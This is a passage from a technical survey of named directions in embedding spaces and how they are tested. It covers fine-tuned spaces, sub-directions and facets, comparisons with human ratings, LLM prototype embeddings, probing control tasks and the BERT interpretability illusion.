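The vector h is the item's new position, each row of D is a new direction, and g contains the item's score on each direction. Training changes W, b and D to bring g as close as possible to the target scores.

In the new space, the top three for "spooky, creepy, scary" are "hospital room", "hospital ward" and "patient room". For "dead, hole, death" they are "grave", "cemetery" and "graveyard". "Fence" no longer appears in any of the ten lists. These results are better, but they mainly show that the network learned its targets, which came from the tags. Fine-tuning also brings back the accidental gaps in word counts that Derrac and Schockaert had wanted to avoid, and the clusters only partly protect against them.

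### Scores with shallow trees

To test the directions, Ager and colleagues trained decision trees one or three levels deep. A one-level tree can use only one direction and one cut-off, so it does well only if some direction nearly matches the category. They used Derrac and Schockaert's films and place types, 18,446 posts from 20 internet newsgroups, and 50,000 film reviews labelled positive or negative. The baseline was latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which describes each text as a mixture of topics and each topic as a distribution over words. These topics are about as readable as named directions but do not depend on a geometric space.

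The table gives F1 scores for MDS spaces before and after fine-tuning.

| Task | One level, before / after | One level, LDA | Three levels, before / after | Three levels, LDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroups | 0.44 / 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.42 / 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Film genres | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.49 / 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Film keywords | 0.31 / 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.32 / 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Film age ratings | 0.46 / 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.49 / 0.51 | 0.48 |
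| Foursquare places | 0.38 / 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.42 / 0.44 | 0.48 |
| GeoNames places | 0.32 / 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.32 |
| OpenCYC places | 0.35 / 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.36 / 0.36 | 0.36 |

Film genres improved most. A single cut-off on one direction now scores 0.57, about the same as the 0.581 of Derrac and Schockaert's rule classifier, which can use up to 25 comparisons. The scores are only roughly comparable because the two experiments split the films differently, but "ranks high on gore" is a far shorter explanation. Like other explanations that use genre words, it is partly circular, because the cluster Ager and colleagues suggest for horror films, "gore, gory, horror, gruesome", includes the name of the genre.

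Elsewhere the gains were small, and the scores on two of the place-type tasks didn't change. LDA did as well or better on every place-type task. Ager and colleagues explain that some of these categories depend on very particular properties, such as geological phenomena, which the directions don't represent well. They used principal component analysis for the positive and negative reviews, which were too numerous for MDS. On that task, fine-tuning raised the score for one-level trees from 0.76 to 0.78 but lowered the score for three-level trees from 0.82 to 0.80. Fine-tuning made little difference on most tasks when tree depth was unlimited.

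Ager and colleagues also found and removed 1,022 duplicates among the 15,000 films. Derrac and Schockaert's earlier tests presumably included these duplicates, so some test films would have had a copy in the training data. That would have helped every classifier, and probably nearest neighbour more than the rules.

### Properties that apply only to some items

Fine-tuning keeps one ranking of all items for each property. Alshaikh and colleagues point out that some properties make sense only for some items. For example, only a film adapted from a book can be more or less faithful to it. Similarly, "left-wing" distinguishes between political organisations but is little use for describing a hospital or an orchestra.

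*Learning Facet-Specific Entity Embeddings* (Alshaikh, 2021) plots a space of organisations in two dimensions. A straight line more or less separates organisations whose descriptions contain words such as "political" and "party" from the rest, but no line does the same for "democratic" and "left-wing". The plot is weak evidence, because groups that overlap in two dimensions may separate easily in a hundred. The paper acknowledges this in a footnote and relies on the classification results instead.

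Their method first finds primary directions much as Derrac and Schockaert do, with a kappa threshold of 0.3. For each cluster, it then trains a new classifier to separate items whose text contains any of the cluster's words from the others, instead of averaging the cluster's directions. The items classified as positive form a domain, such as political organisations. Within each domain, the method repeats the search with a threshold of 0.1, training only on that domain's items. The sub-directions under "gore, gory" include one for "bloody, zombie, massacre" and one for "killings, serial, maniac".

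Every item still gets a score on every sub-direction, even items outside the domain, where a property like "left-wing" may not seem to apply. Combining the domain score with the sub-direction score performed poorly in early tests. Domain boundaries are imprecise. For example, a newspaper might be a borderline political organisation but a very good example of a left-wing one.

A variant removes from each sub-direction d the part that runs along its primary direction p:

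d′ = d − ((d · p) / (p · p)) p

If p = (1, 1) and d = (1, 3), then d · p = 4 and p · p = 2, so d′ = (1, 3) − 2 × (1, 1) = (−1, 1). The new direction d′ is at right angles to p, so moving an organisation along "political" no longer changes its "left-wing" score. The two scores may still be correlated across real organisations, because right angles in the space don't make properties statistically independent.

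### How well random directions do

Alshaikh and colleagues added a comparison with random directions, which was missing from Derrac and Schockaert's tests of decision trees. They drew each coordinate of a random direction from a normal distribution and used held-out data to choose the number of directions, from 100 to 2,500. They tested one-level and three-level trees on the films and place types, and on bands, organisations and buildings described in Wikipedia articles.

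Each cell gives the F1 score of a one-level tree, then that of a three-level tree, in 100-dimensional MDS spaces.

| Task | Random | Primary only | With sub-directions | Orthogonal variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film genres | 0.36 / 0.40 | 0.36 / 0.42 | 0.43 / 0.44 | 0.41 / 0.45 |
| Film keywords | 0.24 / 0.26 | 0.26 / 0.27 | 0.25 / 0.28 | 0.26 / 0.28 |
| Film age ratings | 0.44 / 0.46 | 0.45 / 0.47 | 0.48 / 0.50 | 0.47 / 0.49 |
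| Foursquare places | 0.39 / 0.50 | 0.36 / 0.48 | 0.43 / 0.54 | 0.45 / 0.57 |
| GeoNames places | 0.23 / 0.27 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.20 / 0.32 | 0.28 / 0.34 |
| OpenCYC places | 0.28 / 0.32 | 0.29 / 0.31 | 0.31 / 0.35 | 0.30 / 0.35 |
| Bands: country of origin | 0.29 / 0.28 | 0.34 / 0.33 | 0.40 / 0.43 | 0.38 / 0.39 |
| Organisations: country | 0.40 / 0.44 | 0.67 / 0.65 | 0.66 / 0.71 | 0.67 / 0.69 |
| Buildings: administrative location | 0.27 / 0.29 | 0.37 / 0.31 | 0.49 / 0.45 | 0.46 / 0.37 |

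For films and place types, the primary directions never scored more than 0.02 higher than random ones, and on Foursquare they scored lower. The original method had looked most successful in these two domains. Much of the trees' earlier advantage over raw coordinates may therefore have come from having more directions to choose from, regardless of their names.

The random directions did have the advantage of being more numerous, since a tree can search 2,500 of them for one that happens to fit. In a space with 100 equally important dimensions, the best would typically still be about 70 degrees from any given target. But an MDS space spreads most along its first few dimensions, which largely determine the rankings, so a chance match is easier to find. Alshaikh and colleagues also plotted scores against the number of directions for two tasks, and found that the benefit of sub-directions persisted.

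Poor word choice may be another reason. Alshaikh's lists of the 50 words with the highest kappa in each domain include "rangefinder", "latte" and "curly" for place types, and "sorrow" and "karma" for organisations. The classifiers that produced these scores were trained without a penalty on long weight vectors, which makes chance fits easier.

The named directions predicted an organisation's country far better than random ones did. Wikipedia articles normally mention the country, so a word in the text may almost give the answer.

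Sub-directions did better than the primary directions in most tests. Grouping the same word directions into a two-level hierarchy, without retraining inside each domain, did not consistently help. The gain therefore seems to come from training on the relevant subset, which supports the idea that "left-wing" is easier to find among political organisations. With Doc2Vec, a neural method for embedding documents, all scores were lower but the pattern was broadly the same.

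### Grouping directions into facets

In *Learning Conceptual Spaces with Disentangled Facets*, Alshaikh, Bouraoui and Schockaert (2019) tried to divide a learned space into facets such as genre or language, each containing all the directions of one kind. The facets were meant to resemble the separate domains of Gärdenfors's theory.

The directions alone weren't enough to produce useful facets. A standard algorithm for dividing a space into subspaces put the home-video words "blu" and "disc" in the same facet as "fighting" and "england". Other algorithms did no better, and neither did neural networks trained on the word counts. Useful facets appeared only after Alshaikh and colleagues added word embeddings trained on other text, in which words of the same kind have similar vectors.

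Even then, "horror" tended to be grouped with "scary" and "zombie" instead of "western" and "drama". The researchers therefore kept two words apart if their classifiers accepted too many of the same films. If the "horror" classifier accepts 1,000 films, the "scary" classifier accepts 900 and they share 700, the overlap is 0.7, the smaller of 700/1,000 and 700/900. If the overlap exceeds a limit, tuned to 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, the program treats the words as completely dissimilar.

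The program also finds facets one at a time. It takes the facet whose words cover the most items, removes its subspace and searches what is left, so that it doesn't keep finding slightly different versions of the same facet, such as genre. With these facets, scores on Foursquare rose from 0.34 to 0.45 for one-level trees and from 0.65 to 0.73 for an SVM, but on film genres the score for three-level trees fell from 0.43 to 0.41. Finding all the facets at once often gave lower scores than the undivided space.

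The method needs no labelled items, but it needs outside knowledge about words. Reviews can show that "horror" and "scary" are related, but they don't seem to show that "horror" and "western" are both genres.

### Dimensions chosen in advance

In InterpretE, a method for knowledge graphs, people choose the properties. A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, such as (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw), and embedding models learn a vector for each entity to predict missing triples. In *Towards Interpretable Embeddings*, Jain, Domingues and colleagues choose aspects recorded in the graph, such as whether a person was born in Europe. They train one SVM for each aspect on the existing vectors, and an entity's signed distance from that SVM's boundary becomes one coordinate of its new vector. With two aspects, the new space has two named dimensions.

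This avoids much of the uncertainty about labels, because each label is a recorded fact rather than a word that reviewers happened to use. Jain and colleagues also computed kappa on entities held out of training. Across five embedding models, kappa ranged from 0.93 to 0.96 for a combination of gender and European birth, and from 0.65 to 0.72 for five film genres.

Their other measure is the share of an entity's ten nearest neighbours that have the same chosen aspects. For film genres, it rose from about 0.21 to between 0.72 and 0.81. A large rise is unsurprising because the new vectors contain only the chosen aspects, and the average covers all entities, including those used for training.

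The neighbour score for gender in the YAGO graph is strangely low, at 0.079, even though kappa is nearly 1. In their reply to reviewers, Jain and colleagues say that only about 7% of the people in that graph have a recorded gender. The score probably counts everyone else as sharing nothing with their neighbours.

### Explaining a model trained on the original space

Directions in a reshaped space can explain the decisions of a tree trained on that space, but they may not explain those of a model trained on the original space. Suppose a classifier trained on the original vectors is used to leave creepy places off a map for children. It leaves out fences because "fence" lies far along the original direction for "spooky". In Ager and colleagues' new space, "fence" ranks low on "spooky", so an explanation based on that space would rule out the actual reason. Fine-tuning corrects errors in the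 space, but a faithful explanation of the original model may need to report those errors.

The other methods don't move the original items. A sub-direction is still a direction in the original space, a facet is a subspace of it, and each InterpretE coordinate comes from a direction in it. A researcher could move an item's original vector along any of these and see whether the old model's decision changes. After Ager and colleagues' fine-tuning, this is harder. The change in the original vector that raises the new score j fastest is

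Σᵢ Dⱼᵢ (1 − hᵢ²) Wᵢ

where Wᵢ is the i-th row of W. Because hᵢ differs between items, so does this vector, and "spooky" no longer corresponds to one direction in the original space.

Keeping the original vectors doesn't make an explanation complete either. If a model uses 100 dimensions and InterpretE keeps two aspects, the model's decision may depend on information those aspects leave out. Jain and colleagues describe their vectors as a complement to the originals and recommend the originals for predicting missing facts. They didn't test the new vectors on that task, so their experiments don't show how much of the information used by the original models remains in the named dimensions.

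## Comparison with human ratings

People have to judge whether the directions have the right names, because classification scores can't show this. Derrac and Schockaert therefore used a crowdsourcing platform to ask people which of several terms best described how one film differed from another.

### Choosing the best description

The comparison used the 50 films with the most ratings on IMDb, so that most people would know them, and all 50 × 49 = 2,450 ordered pairs of these films. At least five people judged each pair. They saw four statements of the form "film 1 is more related to *t* than film 2", each with a term *t* chosen by a different method. They could also answer that none applied or that they didn't know. The platform removed people who failed too many test questions, which left 16,170 judgements.

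Two of the methods used directions in the 100-dimensional space. One searched the directions of all the candidate words, while the other searched only the 200 salient directions and took its term from the cluster of the closest one. A third method subtracted PPMI weights without using the space. The fourth used the Tag Genome, which scores how relevant every tag is to each film, and picked the tag with the largest difference in relevance.

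| Answer | Judgements | Share, leaving out "don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Tag Genome | 6,563 | 50% |
| Salient directions | 2,393 | 18% |
| Directions of all words | 2,339 | 18% |
| PPMI weights | 789 | 6% |
| None applies | 1,060 | 8% |
| Don't know | 3,025 | |

Each direction method got about three times as many votes as the PPMI weights, so the space improves on raw word counts. The two direction methods may have taken votes from each other, but their combined 36% is still well below the Tag Genome's 50%.

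The Tag Genome had a large advantage because all its terms were tags that people had attached to films, and it learned their relevance partly from users' feedback. The direction methods took their terms from all the adjectives and noun phrases that were common enough in reviews.

Derrac and Schockaert conclude that the directions often capture the most important difference but sometimes have a poor label. For *Titanic*, one method gave the label "couple". The cluster behind that label also contains "marriage" and "affair", which together describe one of the film's main themes much better. The Tag Genome's tags, by contrast, were always relevant but not always important. For example, it distinguished *Die Hard* from *Django Unchained* by the tag "70 mm", the width of the film stock on which *Die Hard* was released.

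The diagnosis is plausible but rests on examples. A direct test would have shown people the whole cluster instead of one term. For 1,544 of the 2,450 pairs, at least one person preferred the Tag Genome's term and at least one other preferred a term from a direction. Derrac and Schockaert take this as a sign that both methods find reasonable properties, but people choosing almost at random between two weak descriptions would produce the same pattern. For 578 pairs, everyone preferred the Tag Genome's term. Derrac and Schockaert suggest combining the two methods by learning directions for the Tag Genome's own terms, which would keep the names people chose and take the rankings from the space.

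The experiment tested the labels but not the rankings. Someone can agree that "scary" describes the difference between two films without agreeing with how the other 48 are ranked. Testing the rankings requires ratings of many items on the same scale.

### Ordering things on a named scale

Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, collected human ratings for words. They chose each property in advance, then tested whether ranking things along a direction for it matched how people rank them. They used a GloVe embedding, which gives each word a 300-dimensional vector based on the words that occur near it in 42 billion words of web text.

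The direction for size was the average of nine differences, each the vector for "large", "big" or "huge" minus the vector for "small", "little" or "tiny". This equals the average of the three "large" vectors minus the average of the three "small" ones. An animal's predicted size was the dot product of its vector with this direction.

Grand and colleagues used nine categories, most with 50 members: animals, clothing, professions, weather, sports, mythological creatures, cities, US states and first names. They chose 17 properties, including size, danger, wealth and religiosity. Many combinations make no sense, such as first names by temperature, so they tested only 56. For each combination, 25 people rated every item on a slider labeled at its ends with the same words the researchers had used for the direction. The researchers dropped four combinations, such as clothing by size, because the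 raters hardly agreed.

| Test | Correlation with ratings | Pairs in the same order as the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| First names by gender | 0.94 | 87% |
| Median of the 52 tests | 0.47 | 65% |
| Professions by location (indoors or outdoors) | −0.12 | 45% |
| Cities by cost | −0.15 | 47% |

A correlation of 0.47 means the direction accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the ratings. In 32 of the 52 tests, both measures were significantly better than chance. Disagreement among the raters explains little of the remaining variation. When Grand and colleagues split the raters in half, the median correlation between the two halves was 0.94, and the halves put 88% of pairs in the same order.

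Grand and colleagues also divide each direction's share of correctly ordered pairs by the share on which the raters agreed with one another, which gives a median of 74%. This overstates how well the directions match the ratings, because a random order would already score 50/88, or 57%. Measured from the chance level of 50%, a score of 65% is about two fifths of the way to the raters' 88%.

A few extreme items could have produced the successes, since any method that puts whales at one end and mice at the other will correlate with ratings of size. Grand and colleagues therefore removed the ten most extreme items from each of the 32 successful tests. The median correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.47, and the share of pairs ordered correctly fell from 73% to 66%. The raters also agreed less about the remaining items, so the directions seem to capture some of the order in the middle too.

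Both ends of the scale were necessary. With only the "large" words or only the "small" words, the median correlation was 0.06. The vector for a word like "dangerous" reflects everything about how people use the word, and subtracting the vector for "safe" removes much of what the two have in common. A property's direction therefore differs from the vector for its name. Derrac and Schockaert's directions also contrast items with the word and items without it.

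The median correlation also varied by embedding. It was 0.42 with the early language model BERT, 0.41 with FastText, 0.33 with word2vec and 0.26 with ELMo.

### Correcting a direction with ratings

If antonyms give a poor direction, human ratings might improve it. Erk and Apidianaki tried this with the ratings from Grand and colleagues. They looked for a direction along which each word's position matches its rating after scaling and shifting.

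Directions fitted to human ratings alone put 54% of pairs in the right order on words left out of the fitting, little better than the 50% expected by chance. The fit to the other words was perfect, but it was also perfect when Erk and Apidianaki shuffled the ratings among the words. This is because, by Cover's count, there is a direction for every possible order of about 50 words in 300 dimensions.

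They then added the antonyms in two ways, by treating them as extra words with extreme ratings and by penalising directions far from the antonym direction. With both additions, average accuracy in GloVe was 80%, compared with 64% for antonyms alone. Accuracy rose in all 50 combinations of category and property. The average rise was 27 percentage points in the fifth of combinations where antonyms alone had been least accurate, and 2 points in the fifth where they had been most accurate. For US states by cost, for example, accuracy went from 46% to 83%, while for first names by gender it stayed at 87%.

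Part of this gain comes from how they measured accuracy. They fitted each direction to four fifths of the words, then compared the remaining words with each other and with the fitted words. With 50 words, nine in ten of these comparisons involve a fitted word, which is already close to its correct position. If a program gave every new word a middling score, it would place all fitted words from the top half above the new words. This would be right 75% of the time, because a word in the top half outranks three quarters of all words on average. The same holds for the bottom half. The program would score about 72% overall without any information about the new words. The antonym direction doesn't have this advantage, because they did not fit it to any ratings.

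Mean squared error is a better measure of how much the ratings helped. The ratings had a variance of 1, so predicting the average for every word would give an error of about 1. The corrected directions had an error of 0.7 in GloVe, so the ratings did help with new words, but less than the rise from 64% to 80% suggests. In BERT the error was 2.0, which is worse than always predicting the average.

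Among 13 animals left out of the fitting, the antonym direction for size ranked "ant" third largest, after "whale" and "mammoth". The corrected direction moved it down to the middle, between "hamster" and "crow", which is still too high.

### Describing the property to a language model

*Firearms and Tigers are Dangerous, Kitchen Knives and Zebras are Not* (Sommerauer and Fokkens, 2018) tested whether word2vec vectors represent properties such as danger and colour. It trained classifiers to detect properties from the vectors and compared them with a method that only looked for similar words. Tigers and firearms are both dangerous but have little else in common, so if a classifier recognises both and the similarity method doesn't, the vectors must contain something about danger itself. The preliminary results suggested that the vectors represent danger but not colour.

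The likely reason is that people seldom write down what everyone can see. *Extracting Conceptual Spaces from LLMs Using Prototype Embeddings* (Kumar, Chatterjee and Schockaert, 2025) mentions that "green banana" is a more common phrase than "yellow banana", so a method that counts words could easily classify bananas as typically green.

Language models do better on such properties. In 2023, Chatterjee and colleagues tested models on human ratings of the taste of 590 foods. A version of BERT they trained on commonsense properties did as well as GPT-3, a far larger model. In 2024, Kumar and colleagues trained Llama 3 to answer questions such as whether a banana is sweeter than a cucumber, and it did better than the BERT models. But 590 foods make 173,755 pairs for each property, and the answers give only the order of the foods, not how far apart they are.

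The 2025 method again uses directions. It takes the dot product of the model's internal vectors for a phrase such as "food item banana" and for "a very sweet food", which describes a prototype of sweetness. The result is the banana's sweetness score. Computing it requires no human ratings of foods and no antonyms, whose choice can strongly affect the result.

With Llama 3 8B as released, this method puts 53.5% of pairs in the right order, averaged over six taste properties, which is barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. Kumar and colleagues found that general descriptions lie in a different part of the embedding space from the names of particular foods, so they trained the model further using two losses, which are measures of error that training is meant to reduce.

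The first loss teaches the model to match descriptions with examples. GPT-4o generated 123 properties, such as "long river", each with seven examples (the Nile, the Amazon and so on) and four wrong descriptions. Three of the wrong descriptions are related to the right one, such as "short river", and one is absurd, such as "small city". If c is the average vector of the examples, f₀ the vector of the right description and f₁ to f₄ those of the wrong ones, the loss is

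−log( exp(f₀ · c / T) / Σ exp(fₖ · c / T) ), summed over k from 0 to 4

where T controls how much small differences count. Suppose T is 0.1 and the dot products with c are 0.6 for "long river", 0.5 for each related description and 0.1 for the absurd one. The fraction is then 0.47 and the loss 0.75. If training raises the first dot product to 0.8 and leaves the others alone, the fraction becomes 0.87 and the loss falls to 0.14.

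The second loss concerns order. For two items with vectors e₁ and e₂ and a property with vector f, it is

σ(−α · y · (e₁ − e₂) · f)

where σ is the S-shaped function 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), α sets the scale, and y is 1 if the first item should rank higher and −1 if it should rank lower. With α = 10, a correctly ordered pair whose scores differ by 0.2 has a loss of 0.12, and the same pair in the wrong order has a loss of 0.88. Training reduces the first loss plus a multiple of the second. For the taste test, the pairs came from human ratings of rocks, smells and music, so the model never trained on ratings of food.

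With both losses, accuracy rose to 72.6%. The first loss alone achieved 72.4% and the second alone 66.2%, so the main problem had been the mismatch between descriptions and items. Accuracy varied between properties, from about 61% for bitterness to 79% for saltiness. The best model trained to compare foods two at a time reached 71.9%, so this method was no less accurate here despite needing far less computation.

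Because the method gives scores, it can also predict how sweet a food is. The sweetness scores for all 590 foods correlated with the average human ratings at 0.752. Most errors were among moderately sweet foods. The model scored coffee with sugar much too high, and cola and wholemeal bread with jam too low. In a separate test on choosing recipes, Kumar and colleagues found that the method relied too much on shared words and handled negative requests poorly.

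They also tested properties that don't depend on the senses. The table gives the percentage of pairs each method ordered correctly. "Direction" is the prototype method, and "pairwise" is a model trained to compare two items at a time. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, answered the same kind of question without special training.

| Property | Direction, Llama 3 8B | Direction, Mistral 24B | Pairwise, Mistral 24B | GPT-4.1 |
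|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata facts, first set | 65.6 | 66.0 | 65.4 | 81.0 |
| Wikidata facts, second set | 68.6 | 71.6 | 64.0 | 89.4 |
| Size of objects | 75.3 | 66.9 | 88.0 | 98.2 |
| Height of objects | 78.3 | 65.7 | 92.2 | 97.0 |
| Mass of objects | 58.4 | 53.6 | 61.4 | 64.5 |
| Film tags | 71.1 | 72.5 | 62.6 | 72.1 |
| Book tags | 61.6 | 58.0 | 53.8 | 67.1 |

GPT-4.1 has a large lead on facts such as the lengths of rivers and the sizes of objects. Some of that lead must come from having more factual knowledge than the smaller models, but Mistral's results suggest another cause. Mistral orders 92.2% of pairs correctly by height when it compares them directly, but only 65.7% when it uses a direction. The two versions were trained differently, which may explain some of the gap. Even so, a poor ranking along a direction is weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge.

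The film tags are closest to what Derrac and Schockaert wanted to capture. They are 38 adjectives from the Tag Genome, such as "scary" and "quirky", with people's ratings of how well each fits a film. The directions did about as well as GPT-4.1 on these tags, at just over 70%. That is clearly better than chance, but more than a quarter of comparisons such as "this film is scarier than that one" would still contradict the ratings.

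### Directions in image embeddings

Image embeddings often rank pictures more accurately. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *On the rankability of visual embeddings*, tested seven image models on nine collections of pictures. They used linear regression to fit a direction to part of each collection and measured the rank correlation on the rest. For comparison, they repeated the test on untrained versions of the models, fitted a non-linear network to the same embeddings, and retrained the whole image model for the task. The table shows averages over the seven models.

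| Attribute (collection) | Untrained model | Direction | Non-linear | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age of a face (Adience) | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Size of a crowd (UCF-QNRF) | 0.22 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Aesthetics (KonIQ-10k) | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Aesthetics (AVA) | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Head tilted up or down | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Head turned left or right | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
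| Head tilted to one side | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.86 |

For age, crowds and aesthetics, a single direction recovers nearly all the information that the non-linear network can. The directions do badly at capturing whether a head is turned left or right or tilted to one side. The retrained models show that the pictures contain this information, but most of it is missing from the embeddings. Sonthalia and colleagues suspect that head position varied too little in the models' training pictures.

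Very little data is often enough to find a direction. On Adience, the line from one picture of a very young face to one of a very old face gave a rank correlation of about 0.75. CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, places both in one space, so the difference between two phrases also gives a direction. These directions worked less well than those found by regression on pictures. For age on Adience, the best of 100 pairs of phrases reached 0.782, compared with 0.917 for regression. As with Grand and colleagues' word scales, naming both ends of a scale usually worked better than naming one. On KonIQ-10k, the best single phrase reached only 0.103, while the best pair reached 0.547. For crowd size, however, single phrases did better than pairs.

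Most of these attributes are facts, such as the number of people in a crowd. Only the two aesthetics collections contain people's ratings of a subjective quality, and there it is doubtful that the direction measures what it is named for. A direction fitted to the AVA ratings had a correlation of 0.70 with those ratings and 0.45 with the KonIQ-10k ratings. It correlated about as strongly, at 0.49, with the number of people in one collection of crowd pictures. The directions for age transferred better, with correlations of 0.68 from Adience to a second collection of faces and 0.55 from that collection to Adience.

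### Scales inside language models

Agreement with ratings can also be too general to support a particular name for a direction. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* compares directions inside two Llama models with a survey of 1,750 Americans, who rated 360 words on 32 scales such as "soft–hard" and "beautiful–ugly". Every direction correlated with the ratings on its own scale, with correlations ranging from just above 0.3 to over 0.8. The model with 3 billion parameters did slightly better than the one with 70 billion.

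The directions also overlap much as people's ratings do. If people tend to call beautiful things good, the directions for beauty and goodness tend to lie close together. Three dimensions account for over 45% of the variation among the 32 directions in the smaller model and over 33% in the larger one, compared with about 9% if the directions were at right angles to each other. A direction named "beautiful–ugly" must therefore rank words partly by how good they are. People's ratings of beauty also partly reflect goodness, so a high correlation with those ratings doesn't show that the direction is specific to beauty. A stricter test would check whether each direction matches its own scale better than the other 31.

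A single word may also stand for several directions. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (Cowley, Lau and colleagues, 2026) examines "warmer" in Google's Gemma 2 2B, using 18 words and phrases for water, from "ice" to "steam", and temperatures in degrees Celsius. The researchers computed the change in the model's vector from each colder item to each warmer one. Changes among the water words had an average cosine of 0.16 with each other, and changes among the temperatures had an average of 0.24. The average cosine between a change in water and the matching change in degrees was only 0.07. Cowley and colleagues conclude that neither set has one dominant direction for "warmer". The two sets are still arranged similarly, in that pairs of changes that are similar among the water words tend to be similar among the temperatures. The rank correlation is 0.62, compared with about 0.31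 when the researchers shuffled the labels.

This limits how well a direction learned from one kind of thing will apply to another, but the direction could still rank things of the same kind well. If many changes have an average cosine of 0.16 with each other, each has a cosine of about 0.4 with their average, and that average could still put the words in order.

A ranking that agrees perfectly with human ratings and has the right name still would not explain a classifier's decision, because the classifier plays no part in the comparison. The best CLIP models rank the faces in Adience by age with a correlation of over 0.92. Suppose someone trains a linear classifier on the same vectors to sort photographs into indoor and outdoor ones. If its weights are at right angles to the change that ageing makes in a face's vector, ageing will not change the face's score, and age will explain none of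 the classifier's decisions. Erk and Apidianaki also distinguish what a model's vectors contain from what the model relies on. They add that linguists and cognitive scientists are mostly interested in what the vectors contain, but explaining a decision requires evidence of what the model relies on.

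## Control tests and repeated runs

Anyone who looks for patterns in enough directions will find some by chance. To guard against this, researchers can run the same procedure where there is nothing to find, for example on randomly labelled items, and see how good the results look. They can also repeat the procedure with new data or a new random start and see whether they find the same directions.

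### Probes trained on arbitrary labels

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a control test for probes of ELMo, an early language model that gives a word a different vector in each sentence. A probe can predict a word's part of speech from these vectors with 97% accuracy. The vectors may represent grammar, or they may only identify the word, in which case the probe has memorised which part of speech goes with each word, such as "noun" for "dog", from nearly 40,000 training sentences.

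To separate the two explanations, Hewitt and Liang assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. "Dog", for example, might be labelled an adverb in every sentence. Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. Hewitt and Liang call this a control task and define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

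Suppose one probe gets 95 of 100 real tags and 60 of 100 arbitrary tags right, while another gets 96 and 91. Their selectivities are 35 and 5 points. The second probe is slightly more accurate, but it could have done nearly as well by memorising, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about the vectors. Hewitt and Liang's results showed a similar pattern.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Arbitrary tags (%) | Selectivity |
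|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

This is a point in favour of linear probes, and so of directions, although even the linear probe memorised a good deal. Selectivity can also change which layer of a model looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify individual words.

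Others have objected to the design. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb, but has a single tag in a control task. The best strategy for the control is therefore pure memorisation, which makes it unlike any real language task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a method that reached 74.48% on arbitrary tags. This made it look like the least selective of the probes compared, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that the vectors can't encode random labels. If the vectors identify the word, they contain everything needed to look up its tag.

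*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes counting bits instead. One version trains a probe on a small share of the labels, counts the bits needed to correct its predictions for the next share, and repeats this with more and more data. Memorising the labels requires many bits, even if the probe's final accuracy is high.

None of these measures can distinguish a property from a closely related one. For example, a highly selective probe for "scary" may be detecting "gothic" instead. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore overstates the evidence when it interprets high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes" the target property.

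Control tasks also work differently for films. In tagging, the same words appear in the training and test sentences, so memorising their tags helps, whereas each film occurs only once. Holding films out therefore already protects against memorisation, but not against a word that correlates with review length, because that pattern would also hold for new films.

A control from *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) could be adapted to this problem. The paper's probes predict whether patching, which means copying a language model's internal state into another run, will succeed. States from early in a chain of reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The control therefore shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this control, by an average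 of 0.284 AUROC for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure. For films, the equivalent is to shuffle the "scary" labels among films with similar amounts of review text. This would keep any link between the label and the amount of text but remove its link with the content.

### One direction with several meanings

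In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) named directions in the most natural way, by looking at the highest-scoring items. They gave BERT 624,712 sentences from four collections and recorded a 768-coordinate vector for each. Then they sorted the sentences by their values on single coordinates, or "neurons".

The top sentences for neuron 221 from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from a Wikipedia question-answering dataset began with dates, such as "On 15 September 1940", and those from novels described characters taking things out of briefcases and pockets. Each collection on its own would have suggested a clear but different name for the neuron.

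Two annotators then looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were the top ten for some direction or a random draw. Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets for neurons (80%), 27 of 33 sets for random directions (82%) and 4 of 29 random draws (14%). Random directions thus looked as meaningful as neurons. Across the four collections, a neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns.

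The explanation is partly geometric. In a two-dimensional example, the Quora questions might lie high up on a plane and the sentences from novels low down. Along the direction (1, 0), the top question might be at (5, 9) and the top sentence from a novel at (5, −8). Both score 5, but they are 17 units apart. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the top question has neighbours that resemble it and also score high. The top ten then have something in common even if nothing changes steadily along the direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the four collections occupy largely separate regions, since a linear classifier could tell them apart with high accuracy.

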